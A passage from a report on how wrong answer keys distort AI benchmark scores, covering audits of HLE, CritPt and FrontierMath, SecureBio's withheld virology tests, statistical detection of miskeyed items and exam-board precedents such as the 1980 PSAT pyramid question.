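GPT-5.6-Sol gave about 95 accepted answers before the audit and 91 after it, but its score rose by 31 points because the audit removed 86 questions from the denominator. In the formula, $e$ is 43%, and the scores imply that the model matched about 5% of the flawed keys. A low rate is expected because the reviewers looked only at questions that the model had failed.

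Removing questions doesn't show how the model would have done on corrected versions of them. If it had solved the corrected questions as often as the others, it would also have scored 78.7% on all 202. If it had solved half of them, it would have scored 66%. Ansari and colleagues report that in many cases the model had given a correct solution to a question with a wrong key, which favours the higher figure.

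Their results on CMT-Benchmark also suggest that the test had understated the model's ability, and are better evidence of this than the larger jump on HLE. Experts reviewed every question regardless of the model's answer, repaired 29 of the 30 flawed ones and removed only one. On this nearly unchanged set of questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or about 12 more right answers. A repair can still make a question easier by spelling out an assumption, so even these two scores aren't perfectly comparable. Zhai and colleagues also kept the questions they corrected, and their revision of HLE as a whole raised scores by a smaller 7 to 10 points.

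The number of model mistakes among the 98 failures is uncertain. Two people reviewed 84 of the questions and disagreed on 24, which a third person then settled. In 13 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 13, the number of model mistakes could have been as high as 21, and most of the 98 failures would still be attributed to the test. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more willing to find fault with the question.

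The model does make real mistakes on the questions that remained. It gave an acceptable answer in at most one of four attempts on 19 of the 116. One of these was about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model reasoned from the fragments' centre of mass as if they had all landed at once, although the question allowed them to land at different times.

### An audit that starts from one model's failures

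Checking only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures also affects its comparison with other models. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6.3 points to 13.8, mostly because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had about 13 more right answers than Gemini, which is 6.3% of 202 but 11% of 116. The rest of the increase came from Gemini losing more of its right answers (7.5, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5.6-Sol). Claude Fable 5 was practically level with GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and three points behind afterwards.

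The way questions were selected for review may have contributed to this. If Claude Fable 5 matched a defective key and GPT-5.6-Sol did not, the reviewers saw the question and removed it, so Claude Fable 5 lost a point. If only GPT-5.6-Sol matched the defective key, nobody reviewed the question, and GPT-5.6-Sol kept its point. The differences amount to only three or four answers, which is about how much scores vary between runs, so the selection may have had little effect here. An auditor who wants to rank models should still avoid selecting questions this way.

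*The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, describes the same problem and a low-effort partial remedy. In each puzzle, the solver has to find one word that fits three clues. The team first checked every rejected answer from a few models and one person for alternatives that also fitted. They then realised that this was unfair to the other models, whose unexpected but valid answers nobody had checked. Reviewing all 18,866 different wrong answers was not feasible, so they checked every unreviewed answer that had come up at least six times. They accepted only three of those 532 answers and rescored every system with the expanded key.

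That result is reassuring for the puzzles, where most answers marked wrong really were wrong. It would not hold for the HLE physics questions, but auditors can use the same procedure there, pooling the rejected answers from all models and starting with the most common ones.

### Which errors change a ranking

Most corrections have barely changed the rankings. In the medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the order of the twelve models hardly changed after 125 questions were removed. When Guo applied the strict scoring to ImageNet-Hard, the top ten classifiers moved by at most two places, and the old and new rankings of all 103 classifiers had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical.

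In the formula for the gap, the second term is zero if two models match wrong keys equally often. The wrong keys then multiply the gap by $1-e$, which shrinks it but can't change the models' order. Models that learned from similar texts in similar ways probably have similar matching rates. A ranking is at risk when one competitor differs from the rest, such as a human, a model trained on a different kind of data, or one that has seen the answers.

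*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a way to look for such competitors. The method comes from school testing, where item response theory models the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly as a function of ability. The audit covered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and 114 AI models. For each item, the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key is

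$$P(\theta)=c+(d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+\exp[-k(\theta-b)]}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $k$ is how sharply the item separates weak from strong models, and $c$ is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The important parameter is $d$, the chance that an extremely able model matches the key, which acts as the ceiling for a single item. It should be close to 1 for any sound item, however hard. If the key is wrong, strong models give the same answer as each other but not the one in the key, and the curve falls as ability rises.

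The audit fits this curve to each item twice, with $d$ fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flags the item if the second fit is better. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key according to GPT-5.4, which judged each case from other models' arguments for and against the key. Counting how many of the ten strongest models missed the key did almost as well, at 91.5%, so a test's owner could get most of the benefit without fitting curves.

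An audit can use its list of likely key errors to check how often each model agrees with them. The reward model with the 78% matching rate was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranked high on the public leaderboard of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The audit flagged 139 of the 1,373 RewardBench 2 items it analysed, or about 10%. If the model's 78% rate and its peers' 38% rate apply to that benchmark, the model gained about four points on its peers by agreeing with doubtful keys ($0.10\times0.40$), which is enough to move it up a crowded leaderboard.

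The model's training data may overlap with the benchmark, since its developers used 40 million pairs of answers from public collections. They may also have selected training data or model versions according to benchmark results. The pattern of answers doesn't show which of these happened or prove that the developers did anything deliberate.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for small or specialised tests. First, it needs many models to be accurate. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, but this fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with 7. Second, the method assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right. It flagged 6 of 165 items on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys two independent experts had confirmed. According to the audit, these were probably false alarms, in which weaker models guessed at random and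 stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong answer. Scores alone can't distinguish this from a wrong key, so a specialist has to read the question.

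## How withheld biology items are written and checked

Outsiders can't read the questions in a withheld biology test, so they have to judge its answer keys by how the makers wrote and checked them. SecureBio has described this process in most detail for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which several AI developers use.

### Writing and reviewing the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wanted questions about laboratory problems that virologists cannot solve by looking them up. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and on average they had almost six. Sixty-eight of them submitted over 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited every question. People without expertise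 then tried to answer the questions with a web search, and SecureBio discarded those they could answer. After these steps, 322 questions remained.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57. The two figures may count different groups, such as everyone who submitted a question and everyone whose questions were kept.

SecureBio's undated project document for question writers describes a test very similar to VCT, with practical laboratory questions, images and the same minimum experience, but does not name VCT. SecureBio paid for each completed question and invited writers to write more if their first set was suitable. It also offered $200 to anyone who recommended a specialist, if at least five of that person's questions were in the final test. It did not allow writers to draft questions with AI tools.

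These incentives probably produced fewer trick questions than the incentives at Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where reviewers looked only at questions that AI models had failed. SecureBio's authors got more work by writing questions that other specialists accepted. SecureBio also does not mention testing drafts on AI models. If it did no such testing, VCT avoided the kind of screening that probably raised the share of wrong keys in HLE.

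The web-search test could also have raised the share of wrong keys, because it dropped sound questions that were easy to look up but kept any whose wrong key differed from the answer online. If there were close to 500 drafts, SecureBio kept about 64% of them, so the test could have made wrong keys at most about 1.6 times as common, compared with about five times for HLE's screen.

The web test may even have removed some questions with wrong keys. For example, a non-expert might have found the misleading slide behind HLE's ampule question and given the recorded answer. SecureBio's rule would then have removed the question.

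### What "double-blind" review leaves open

SecureBio calls its review double-blind, which in scientific publishing means that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identity. Anonymity helps reviewers criticise a senior colleague's question freely, but it does not mean that they worked out their own answer before seeing the key. SecureBio does not say in its post whether they did.

The order matters because a reviewer who sees the author's answer first has to decide whether it is plausible, and a wrong answer from an experienced virologist often is. If the reviewer answers the question before seeing the author's answer, any disagreement between them becomes visible.

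If VCT's reviewers had answered each question before seeing the key, they would often have disagreed with it. When SecureBio later gave virologists questions chosen to match their own fields, they averaged only 22.1%. Reviewers who did equally well would have contradicted the key on almost four questions out of five. Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring, because one misjudged statement fails the whole question. An expert who agrees with the key on 74% of the statements would get about 22% of five-statement questions right. Even so, SecureBio would have lost most of the test if it had accepted only the questions on which a reviewer's first answer matched the author's, so reviewers and authors would have had to compare their reasons.

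SecureBio writes that each question represents "a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem". That is stronger support than a single author's opinion, but how much stronger depends on how they reached the consensus. Agreement among three people who each worked out the answer separately is much better evidence than an answer that one person wrote and two others read without objecting.

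SecureBio interprets the low human scores as a sign that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus of their field. It thinks models do better because they have learned from the writing of many specialists. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. This is some evidence that the keys are not just the question writers' personal opinions, because a model that had never seen the keys would be unlikely to match so many of them by luck. It is much weaker evidence about the 56% of questions that o3 missed, where most of the wrong keys would be.

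SecureBio noticed "a few consistent cases" in which AI models' answers differed from the experts' key. It did not say how many there were, which answers were right or whether it changed any keys. Such differences can mean that the key is wrong or that the models make the same mistake, so a specialist needs to check each case.

SecureBio's later work suggests that some of these cases may be real disputes. Seth Donoughe, who led its AI group until he moved to the research organisation RAND, reports in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. If so, a few reviewers may agree on a key that a larger panel would find debatable.

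### From 322 questions to 279

Published reports give two different totals for the number of questions in VCT, and both are correct. SecureBio used 322 questions when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, from May 2026, still refers to 101 text-only questions, the same number as in the original test. Reflection AI gives a total of 279 because it used VCT-V2, a newer version released on 24 July 2026.

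| Questions | Original VCT | VCT-V2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an image | 221 | 172 | −49 |
| Text-only | 101 | 107 | +6 |
| Total | 322 | 279 | −43 |

The new version has six more text-only questions than the old one, so SecureBio did not simply delete 43 faulty questions. It must have written new questions or turned some image questions into text. Ben Mueller of SecureBio, in a piece published alongside Donoughe's, called the forthcoming VCT-2 a "successor" to VCT, which also suggests that it is more than a corrected copy.

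SecureBio removed at least 43 of the original questions, and possibly many more if it wrote many new ones. Neither Mueller nor Reflection AI says why. Some of the old questions may have had wrong keys, but others may have been replaced because they had become too easy, so 13% (43 divided by 322) is not an error rate.

Knowing why SecureBio changed the test would help outsiders judge how common wrong keys are in the new version. If SecureBio removed questions because specialists had rejected their keys, VCT-V2 should have fewer wrong keys than the original. If it removed questions because models were getting them right, wrong keys probably became more common, as in HLE.

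Comparing scores across the two versions can also be misleading. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the original VCT, including the questions with images. Reflection AI's Beam model also scored 52%, but on the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2, so the equal percentages don't show equal knowledge of virology.

### SecureBio's other knowledge tests

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about pathogens that a panel of experts chose as especially worrying. Reflection AI used a release dated 9 July 2026. OpenAI had already used the test by August 2025, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous its downloadable models could become.

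SecureBio modelled HPCT on VCT, but it may have copied only the style of question and not the review process. Reflection AI states that subject-matter experts "developed and validated" all 100 questions. Validation could mean anything from a colleague reading through the answers to several specialists solving each question independently. HPCT has the strongest case for secrecy of SecureBio's four knowledge tests because its questions deal directly with pathogens of concern. The public knows less about how HPCT was checked than about how VCT was checked.

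The accounts of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) are similarly short. A panel of experts selected methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and specialists with PhD-level training wrote and reviewed the 200 questions. These methods are common, so SecureBio should have had little trouble finding qualified reviewers.

World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that only a small number of experts have, and Mueller writes that success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. This leaves fewer people who could notice an error in the answer key. Each question comes with a reference explanation as well as a rubric, which may help a little, because a reviewer can follow an argument without already knowing the answer. But the 96 questions belong to 46 scenarios, with up to six questions each, so one misunderstanding about a scenario could introduce errors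 into several questions.

WCB has also grown, from 70 questions in the version OpenAI described in August 2025 to 96 in the February 2026 release that Reflection AI used. SecureBio may have corrected older keys when it added questions. Unless it publishes a list of changes, readers can't tell whether a model's score changed because the model improved or because the test changed.

Many organisations rely on the same few tests. Mueller says that all the leading AI companies and all major government AI agencies work with SecureBio's AI team. They may not all use the same questions, but OpenAI and Reflection AI have both reported results on VCT, and a third-party web page titled *SecureBio* lists VCT among the tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An error in VCT's answer key could lower the scores in several companies' reports at once, and comparing those reports would not reveal it.

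Some of SecureBio's newer tests depend less on an expert's recorded answer. In one task of its Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, an AI agent designs DNA fragments, and a program checks the design against four fixed rules. The rules may be too strict or too lenient, but a specialist can check four rules much faster than 100 answer keys. Other tasks still use AI judges and a rubric. SecureBio keeps another set of agent tests, ABLE, for independent assessments and does not license it openly.

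### Questions built around a deliberate mistake

A question writer can also make the key more reliable by putting a mistake into a procedure that works. FutureHouse, which later reviewed HLE's chemistry and biology answers, did this for part of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that it only partly released. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the writers of LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions changed or left out individual steps in published laboratory protocols. The question describes an outcome, and the model has to identify which step to change or add.

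Writers can start from the original protocol when they write the key, and a reviewer who has the protocol can compare it with the version in the question. Relying on a published protocol also makes the questions vulnerable to contamination, because a model may have learned the protocol during training.

OpenAI tried to avoid this with TroubleshootingBench. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each with a realistic mistake and a description of the failed result. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and 12 other experts with PhDs took the test to provide a human baseline.

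*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that scientists submitted over 100 protocols and that OpenAI kept 52 after experts checked the material. The final test therefore has 156 questions. About half of the protocols were dropped, but not necessarily for wrong answer keys, because a protocol can also be unclear or too similar to another.

Because the author plants the mistake and knows which step is wrong, the key is unlikely to misidentify that step, but it may not list every good answer. Suppose the author of a yogurt recipe shortens the incubation from eight hours to four and describes the result as too thin. The keyed answer is to incubate for longer. If the recipe also uses a temperature at the cool end of the usual range, a solver might suggest warming the milk by a few degrees, which could work too. A reviewer who knows where the mistake is may never think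 of this second remedy.

TroubleshootingBench also has no published document for reviewers to consult, unlike ProtocolQA. If a scientist misremembers a step, only someone with experience of the same procedure is likely to notice, and all three questions about that procedure may be affected. For finding errors, the test's 156 questions are therefore closer to 52 independent pieces of work.

OpenAI also changed ProtocolQA for its own use, replacing the multiple-choice format with short written answers that a GPT-4o model graded. This stops models from guessing the right option, but the grader can make errors. Because a developer can change a test's format without changing its answer key, two companies' results on "ProtocolQA" may not measure quite the same thing.

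### The published details side by side

WMDP is a useful comparison because its questions are public. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Choosing checkers from different organisations is a good precaution because people who work together often share habits and assumptions. The descriptions of HPCT, MBCT and WCB contain nothing as specific as this.

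The table combines accounts from the people who made the tests and the developers who used them. "Not stated" means that these accounts don't give the detail.

| Test | Who wrote the items | Reviewers per item | Did reviewers answer before seeing the key? | Did AI models screen the drafts? | Items rejected or replaced | Rate of key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, original | 68 virologists | "A few" experts agreed on each | Not stated | No such step described | At least 178 of over 500 drafts | Not stated, but "a few" keys in doubt |
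| VCT-V2 | Virology experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At least 43 from the original | Not stated |
| HPCT | Subject-matter experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MBCT | PhD-level specialists | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| WCB | Experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists with PhDs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About half of over 100 protocols | Not stated |
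| WMDP | Academics and consultants | At least two | Not stated | Not stated | Sensitive material removed | Not stated, but outsiders can check |

The accounts give the most detail about who wrote the questions and the least about whether anyone independently reached the same answers. Qualifications are easy to report and sound reassuring, but they don't guarantee correct answers, since specialists also wrote HLE's questions. The number of drafts that reviewers rejected because of a wrong answer would be more useful for estimating the error rate.

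The existing rejection figures can't fill that gap. SecureBio dropped more than a third of its VCT drafts, but some of those had correct keys and failed only because a non-expert could find the answer online. A high rejection rate may also mean either that the reviewers were strict or that the drafts were so poor that even lenient reviewers rejected many of them.

### Why the makers disclose so little

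In its document for question writers, SecureBio gives the risk of contamination as one reason for secrecy. That risk was also part of the reason it banned AI tools from the drafting. SecureBio promised to keep the questions away from AI developers and to share the results with organisations that have a record of handling such data responsibly. Developers have since run several of SecureBio's tests themselves, so the results for each company now depend on more people keeping the questions private.

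Contamination is probably a stronger reason to keep VCT questions secret than the danger of any single question. SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous, and describes the remaining techniques as standard methods that laboratories use daily for beneficial research.

People who answer the questions without having helped write them must also keep them secret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help beginners, assigned each of 60 VCT questions and 20 WCB questions to two participants, who agreed not to share them outside the study. If a participant had spotted a mistake, the researchers could have told SecureBio, but the public would not have heard about it. Beginners were unlikely to find many mistakes, though. The virologists who provided the human baseline were much better able to find them, since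 they answered questions in their own fields.

Li and colleagues object that private testing limits scientific work on measuring and reducing misuse. They published WMDP partly for this reason.

A test can also be published in part. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse pathogen genomes for disease surveillance, released example tasks and restricted access to the full set, citing "biosecurity research practice". Outsiders can judge from the examples whether the tasks are clear, but they would need the answers to check the keys, and the public part contains only task prompts and descriptive information. If the test's makers choose the examples, these may also be better than average and overstate the quality of the full set. A random sample would avoid that problem, but some of the sampled questions might be too sensitive to release.

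None of these reasons applies to the missing entries in the table. Publishing how many specialists reviewed each question, or how many answer keys changed after review, would reveal nothing about a pathogen and would not help a model cheat. A test maker may have other reasons for leaving these figures out. It may not have kept records, or it may worry that a published error rate would make a careful test look worse than a careless one with no published rate.

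### Are specialist-written keys better?

SecureBio argues that its answer keys can be trusted because it recruits people with laboratory experience and has other experts check their work. Mueller adds that a large network of specialists helps keep the content of its tests "world-class". Supporters of this approach often contrast it with crowd-sourced tests such as HLE, where almost anyone with a hard question could contribute.

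WMDP cost over $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or about $48 each, which had to cover writing and at least two checks. HLE's prizes alone came to $500,000, an average of $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. HLE offered more per question, so payment is not the main difference between the two. However, HLE paid for the questions its organisers considered best, and its reviews were brief.

Experts wrote VCT's questions about problems from their own work, other experts edited them, and nobody needed to trick a model. This process probably produced fewer wrong keys than HLE's. But experts can still mistake a habit of their own laboratory for a general rule, and a reviewer with different habits may defer to them.

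Questions can still be flawed after several rounds of review by specialists, as the later check of BioEVAL showed, although most of the objections there were about wording. SecureBio's reviewers may have been more careful, but only a new check of the finished test could show that.

Such a check is becoming harder. Donoughe points out that experts can no longer supply reliable answers once AI systems outperform the best of them. The pre-release GPT-5.5 already scored higher on VCT than every specialist who had taken the test. When such a model's answer differs from the key, a reviewer who scores far below the model is poorly placed to judge whether the model or the key is right, although several reviewers who examine the model's reasons together may still be able to.

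SecureBio is therefore working on questions that an experiment can answer. A model predicts the result of original laboratory work, and the observed result becomes the answer key. An experiment can go wrong too, but its result does not depend on what specialists already believe. Donoughe acknowledges that this will not work for new ideas or judgements, whose value may become clear only much later. It could work for some troubleshooting questions, because a laboratory can test whether the recommended remedy makes the procedure succeed. Testing several hundred questions this way would take far more time than asking another virologist.

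## What happened when outsiders checked other secret tests

Specialists have rechecked a few tests whose questions or answers were secret. In one physics test and one mathematics test, they found flaws in about two-fifths of the problems. School exams have a longer record of such checks, and that record also shows which kinds of answer-key errors a test's owner is likely to miss.

### CritPt: readable questions, hidden answers

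CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Outsiders can read the problems but not the official solutions, and the scoring service returns only an overall percentage. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the best models available, averaged 32.3% over five attempts.

Ansari and colleagues doubted this, because physicists were telling them the models did well in practice. They found specialists for 56 of the 70 problems. Each reviewer solved a problem independently, and that answer became the new key. The reviewers judged 21 of the 56 problems flawed (37.5%), repaired 19 and dropped two. One repaired problem asked for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins but did not say which of two common ways of writing a spin it used, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

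| | Artificial Analysis | Audit, original wording | Audit, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| Attempts averaged | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Key | Official, unpublished | Derived by the reviewers | Derived by the reviewers |
| Scoring | Official CritPt service | AI judge adapted from HLE | AI judge adapted from HLE |
| Tools | Artificial Analysis's own setup | Coding agent with tools | Coding agent with tools |
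| GPT-5.6-Sol's score | 32.3% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Most of the rise in the score came before anyone changed the wording of the problems, and the choice of which problems to audit explains little of it. The official score of 32.3% means about 23 accepted answers out of 70. Even if all 23 were among the 56 audited problems, the model would have scored only 40% on those. The audit accepted about 46 answers, at least 23 more than the official scoring had.

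Tools may account for some of the difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the repaired set. The remaining possible causes are the official keys, the official grading and the wording of the problems. To show that a grader made a mistake, a reviewer needs the model's answer, the key and the mark for that question, but the CritPt reviewers had only the model's answers. If the official service rejected an answer that a reviewer thought correct, outsiders could not tell whether the key was wrong or the program had failed to recognise a correct answer.

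Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, since the wording was the same. They point to a similar problem in PRISM-Physics, another of their six tests, where 48 of 74 rejections were grader errors. In one case, a four-part answer about a diver matched the key in every part but scored zero.

Bad grading is a plausible explanation for CritPt too, but replacing the answer key can also hide a flaw in the question. In the spin problem, the official solution may have used one convention while the model and the reviewer both used the other. The model would then fail under the official key and pass under the reviewer's, even though the question's wording hadn't changed. This could explain some of the extra accepted answers.

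The repairs themselves made little difference to GPT-5.6-Sol's score, which went from about 46 right answers out of 56 to 47 out of 54. It had apparently made the same assumptions as the reviewers in most of the flawed problems. Those assumptions may simply have been the natural ones. But the reviewers were allowed to use AI tools, and if some of them relied on a model to derive an answer, a match with GPT-5.6-Sol's answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Each problem also had only one reviewer, although paired reviewers in the team's other physics audits often disagreed.

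Anthropic had CritPt checked separately. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes expert corrections to 31 problem statements, as Ansari and colleagues report. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts on the corrected version. The two checks used different models, corrections and judges, so the closeness of 88.4% to 87.5% means little. The more useful result is that a second group of experts also wanted to change a large share of the problems. Anthropic gains from higher scores, but it would have had no obvious reason to correct the wording of sound problems.

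Physicists wrote CritPt's questions about their own fields, and their review still let through many incomplete ones. How many wrong keys it let through is unknown. The size of the jump can't be applied to biology, because much of it may come from a program mishandling formulas, which matters little when an answer is a set of letters. A physicist who can read a problem can solve it without the official solution, but a virologist can't do the same for a withheld item without seeing it.

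### FrontierMath: from 7% to 42%

Epoch AI keeps most of the questions and answers in its FrontierMath test private, and only 12 problems are public. The test began with 350 problems, in three ordinary tiers and a harder fourth. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

Epoch AI's published error figures changed a great deal:

| Date | What the figure covers | Share of problems |
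|---|---|---|
| Original release, 2024 | Estimated share with a fatal ambiguity, a wrong key or a faulty checking script | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Errors addressed in the second version | 42% |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which also used a cautious allowance of 10%. The 2% counted only errors that someone had noticed, and few people are in a position to notice errors on a private test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced the AI-assisted review on 11 May 2026 and said that most flags were probably valid. The human review that followed ended with a higher count of flawed problems than the May notice had given, so the AI flags were not mostly false alarms. Some of the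 additional errors may have come from AI checks still running in May.

According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed 5. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in the fourth tier, which is the hardest, and removed 7. The share with errors was similar, at 43% in the first three tiers and 38% in the fourth. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and less than 2% of the others, which suggests that errors in the hardest problems are more difficult to repair.

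Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth.

The errors also affect how to interpret an earlier experiment. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems to estimate how much of the benchmark models of the time could solve. One run solved 29% and all 32 together solved 46%, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. Across all runs of all models, 165 problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that the share solved through repeated runs would level off below 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

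Wrong keys produce the same levelling-off, because a model that keeps finding the correct answer will keep being marked wrong. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at ten of the unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Either excessive difficulty or wrong keys would produce that result. Of the 290 problems, 125 had never been solved. If 43% of the 290 had errors, about 124 were flawed. The unsolved problems and the flawed ones need not be the same, but many that seemed out of reach may only have had a wrong key or an ambiguous question.

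OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, had outside access to much of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in the fourth tier with their solutions. OpenAI may have reported errors privately, but the large correction came from Epoch AI's own review. When several developers use the same biology test, they may not check it any better.

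Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own test look worse. The episode shows that an owner's first estimate can be about six times too low even when the owner is candid and experts wrote the test. It also shows that an owner can correct a private test without making it public.

Biology tests are harder to correct in this way, because repeating a derivation won't settle a troubleshooting question, and no program can check a claim about why a cell culture died. A mathematics test can even do without an answer key. For a newer set of 68 open problems, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes asking for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people only have to check that the problem itself is stated correctly.

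The figures of 38% and 42% also shouldn't be treated as typical of secret tests. The physicists chose their tests partly because the scores looked too low. Tests with reasonable-looking scores are audited less often, and audits that find nothing get less attention.

### How exam boards check keys before releasing scores

Exam boards also keep their questions secret until the day of the test, and they have been looking for wrong answer keys for much longer. Some of this checking happens before the test. At NBME, which develops medical examinations in the United States, committees review, refine and approve each question, sometimes over several rounds (NBME, 2026). *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* reports that more than 300 outside experts, on about 40 committees, are involved in that exam.

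Boards then check again after candidates have answered, while the scores are still provisional. *Quality Control Procedures in the Scoring, Equating, and Reporting of Test Scores* (Allalouf, 2007) describes the steps. The board computes temporary scores and looks at how candidates of different ability answered each question, a step called *item analysis*. Specialists reread any question with a strange pattern. The board removes flawed questions, repeats the analysis if it has changed the key, and only then computes the final scores. Allalouf considers skipping item analysis a critical mistake, even for a test form the board has used before, because a new typing error in the booklet can make an old key wrong.

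The method relies on strong candidates choosing the correct answer more often than weak ones. Here are two invented multiple-choice questions, both with a wrong key:

| | Weakest quarter of candidates | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Typing slip: chose the keyed answer | 20% | 5% |
| Typing slip: chose the correct answer | 30% | 85% |
| Shared mistake: chose the keyed answer | 35% | 70% |
| Shared mistake: chose the correct answer | 25% | 20% |

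A mistyped letter in the answer key is easy to spot because almost all the best candidates lose the point, but a question looks sound when those candidates make the same mistake as its author.

Allalouf writes that item analysis can detect most answer-key problems, which is likely if most of them are slips. Boards can also use it early. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT* describes a simulation with 1,200 candidates per run and eight miskeyed questions in a pool of more than 1,400. One warning sign it uses is a low ceiling on scores for a single question, which auditors have also used to find wrong keys in AI benchmarks. But *Miskey Cues* cautions that statistics give only warning signs and that the analyst must also know the content.

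Small samples are the main obstacle to using this method on a withheld biology test. Exam boards have thousands of candidates, while probably only a handful of specialists answer each biology item. Allalouf recommends a modified analysis for small samples. AI models can serve as extra candidates, but the method works much less well with only a few models.

### The pyramid question

The best-known failure of such checks was on the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test (PSAT), which about 830,000 American students took in October 1980. One question showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. All the faces except the square were equilateral triangles of the same size. The question asked how many exposed faces the solid would have if a triangular face of one pyramid were placed exactly on a triangular face of the other.

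The keyed answer was seven, because the pyramids have four and five faces and two of those nine disappear where they meet. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* explains that the correct answer is five. On two sides, a triangle from one pyramid lies in the same plane as a triangle from the other, so each pair becomes a single face. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old student in Florida, noticed the error and objected.

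The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, accepted his answer. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that the correction raised about 250,000 scores by one to ten points and cost $110,000.

Wainer (1981), in the ETS research report *Pyramid Power*, then looked for traces of the error in the answers of almost 830,000 students. He found that even detailed statistical analysis would not have revealed it. Presumably many of the strongest students had subtracted two from nine, as the question's author had. Testing more students would not have helped, because the mistake was shared rather than random.

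After the correction, Lawrence Denenberg, a Harvard doctoral student, pointed out that one pyramid could also be placed inside the other, which gives eight faces. ETS agreed that this was correct in the abstract but refused to credit it, saying the test was meant for ordinary students. An unnamed official told The Harvard Crimson that nothing in the question required the pyramids to be solid. So the question had a key error and was arguably ambiguous too. Owen (1985), in *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, made the general point that only the marking of such tests is objective, since people write the questions and choose the answers.

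ETS later studied another faulty question, which was about a rolling circle and appeared on the SAT, the college admission test. In *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) examined the answers of more than 100,000 students and used a physical model. They concluded that the question could be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference.

These two bad questions show that a professional organisation with a large staff and huge samples can miss an error that one student finds by thinking about the question, but they don't give an error rate for school exams. The pyramid dispute was easier to settle than one about laboratory work would be, because anyone can build the solid out of cardboard.

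### Publishing the questions after the exam

To raise an objection like Lowen's, an outsider has to see the question and the official answer. A 1979 New York law gave applicants to colleges and professional schools the right to see both. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* lists the PSAT, the SAT and the medical and law school admission tests among those the law covers.

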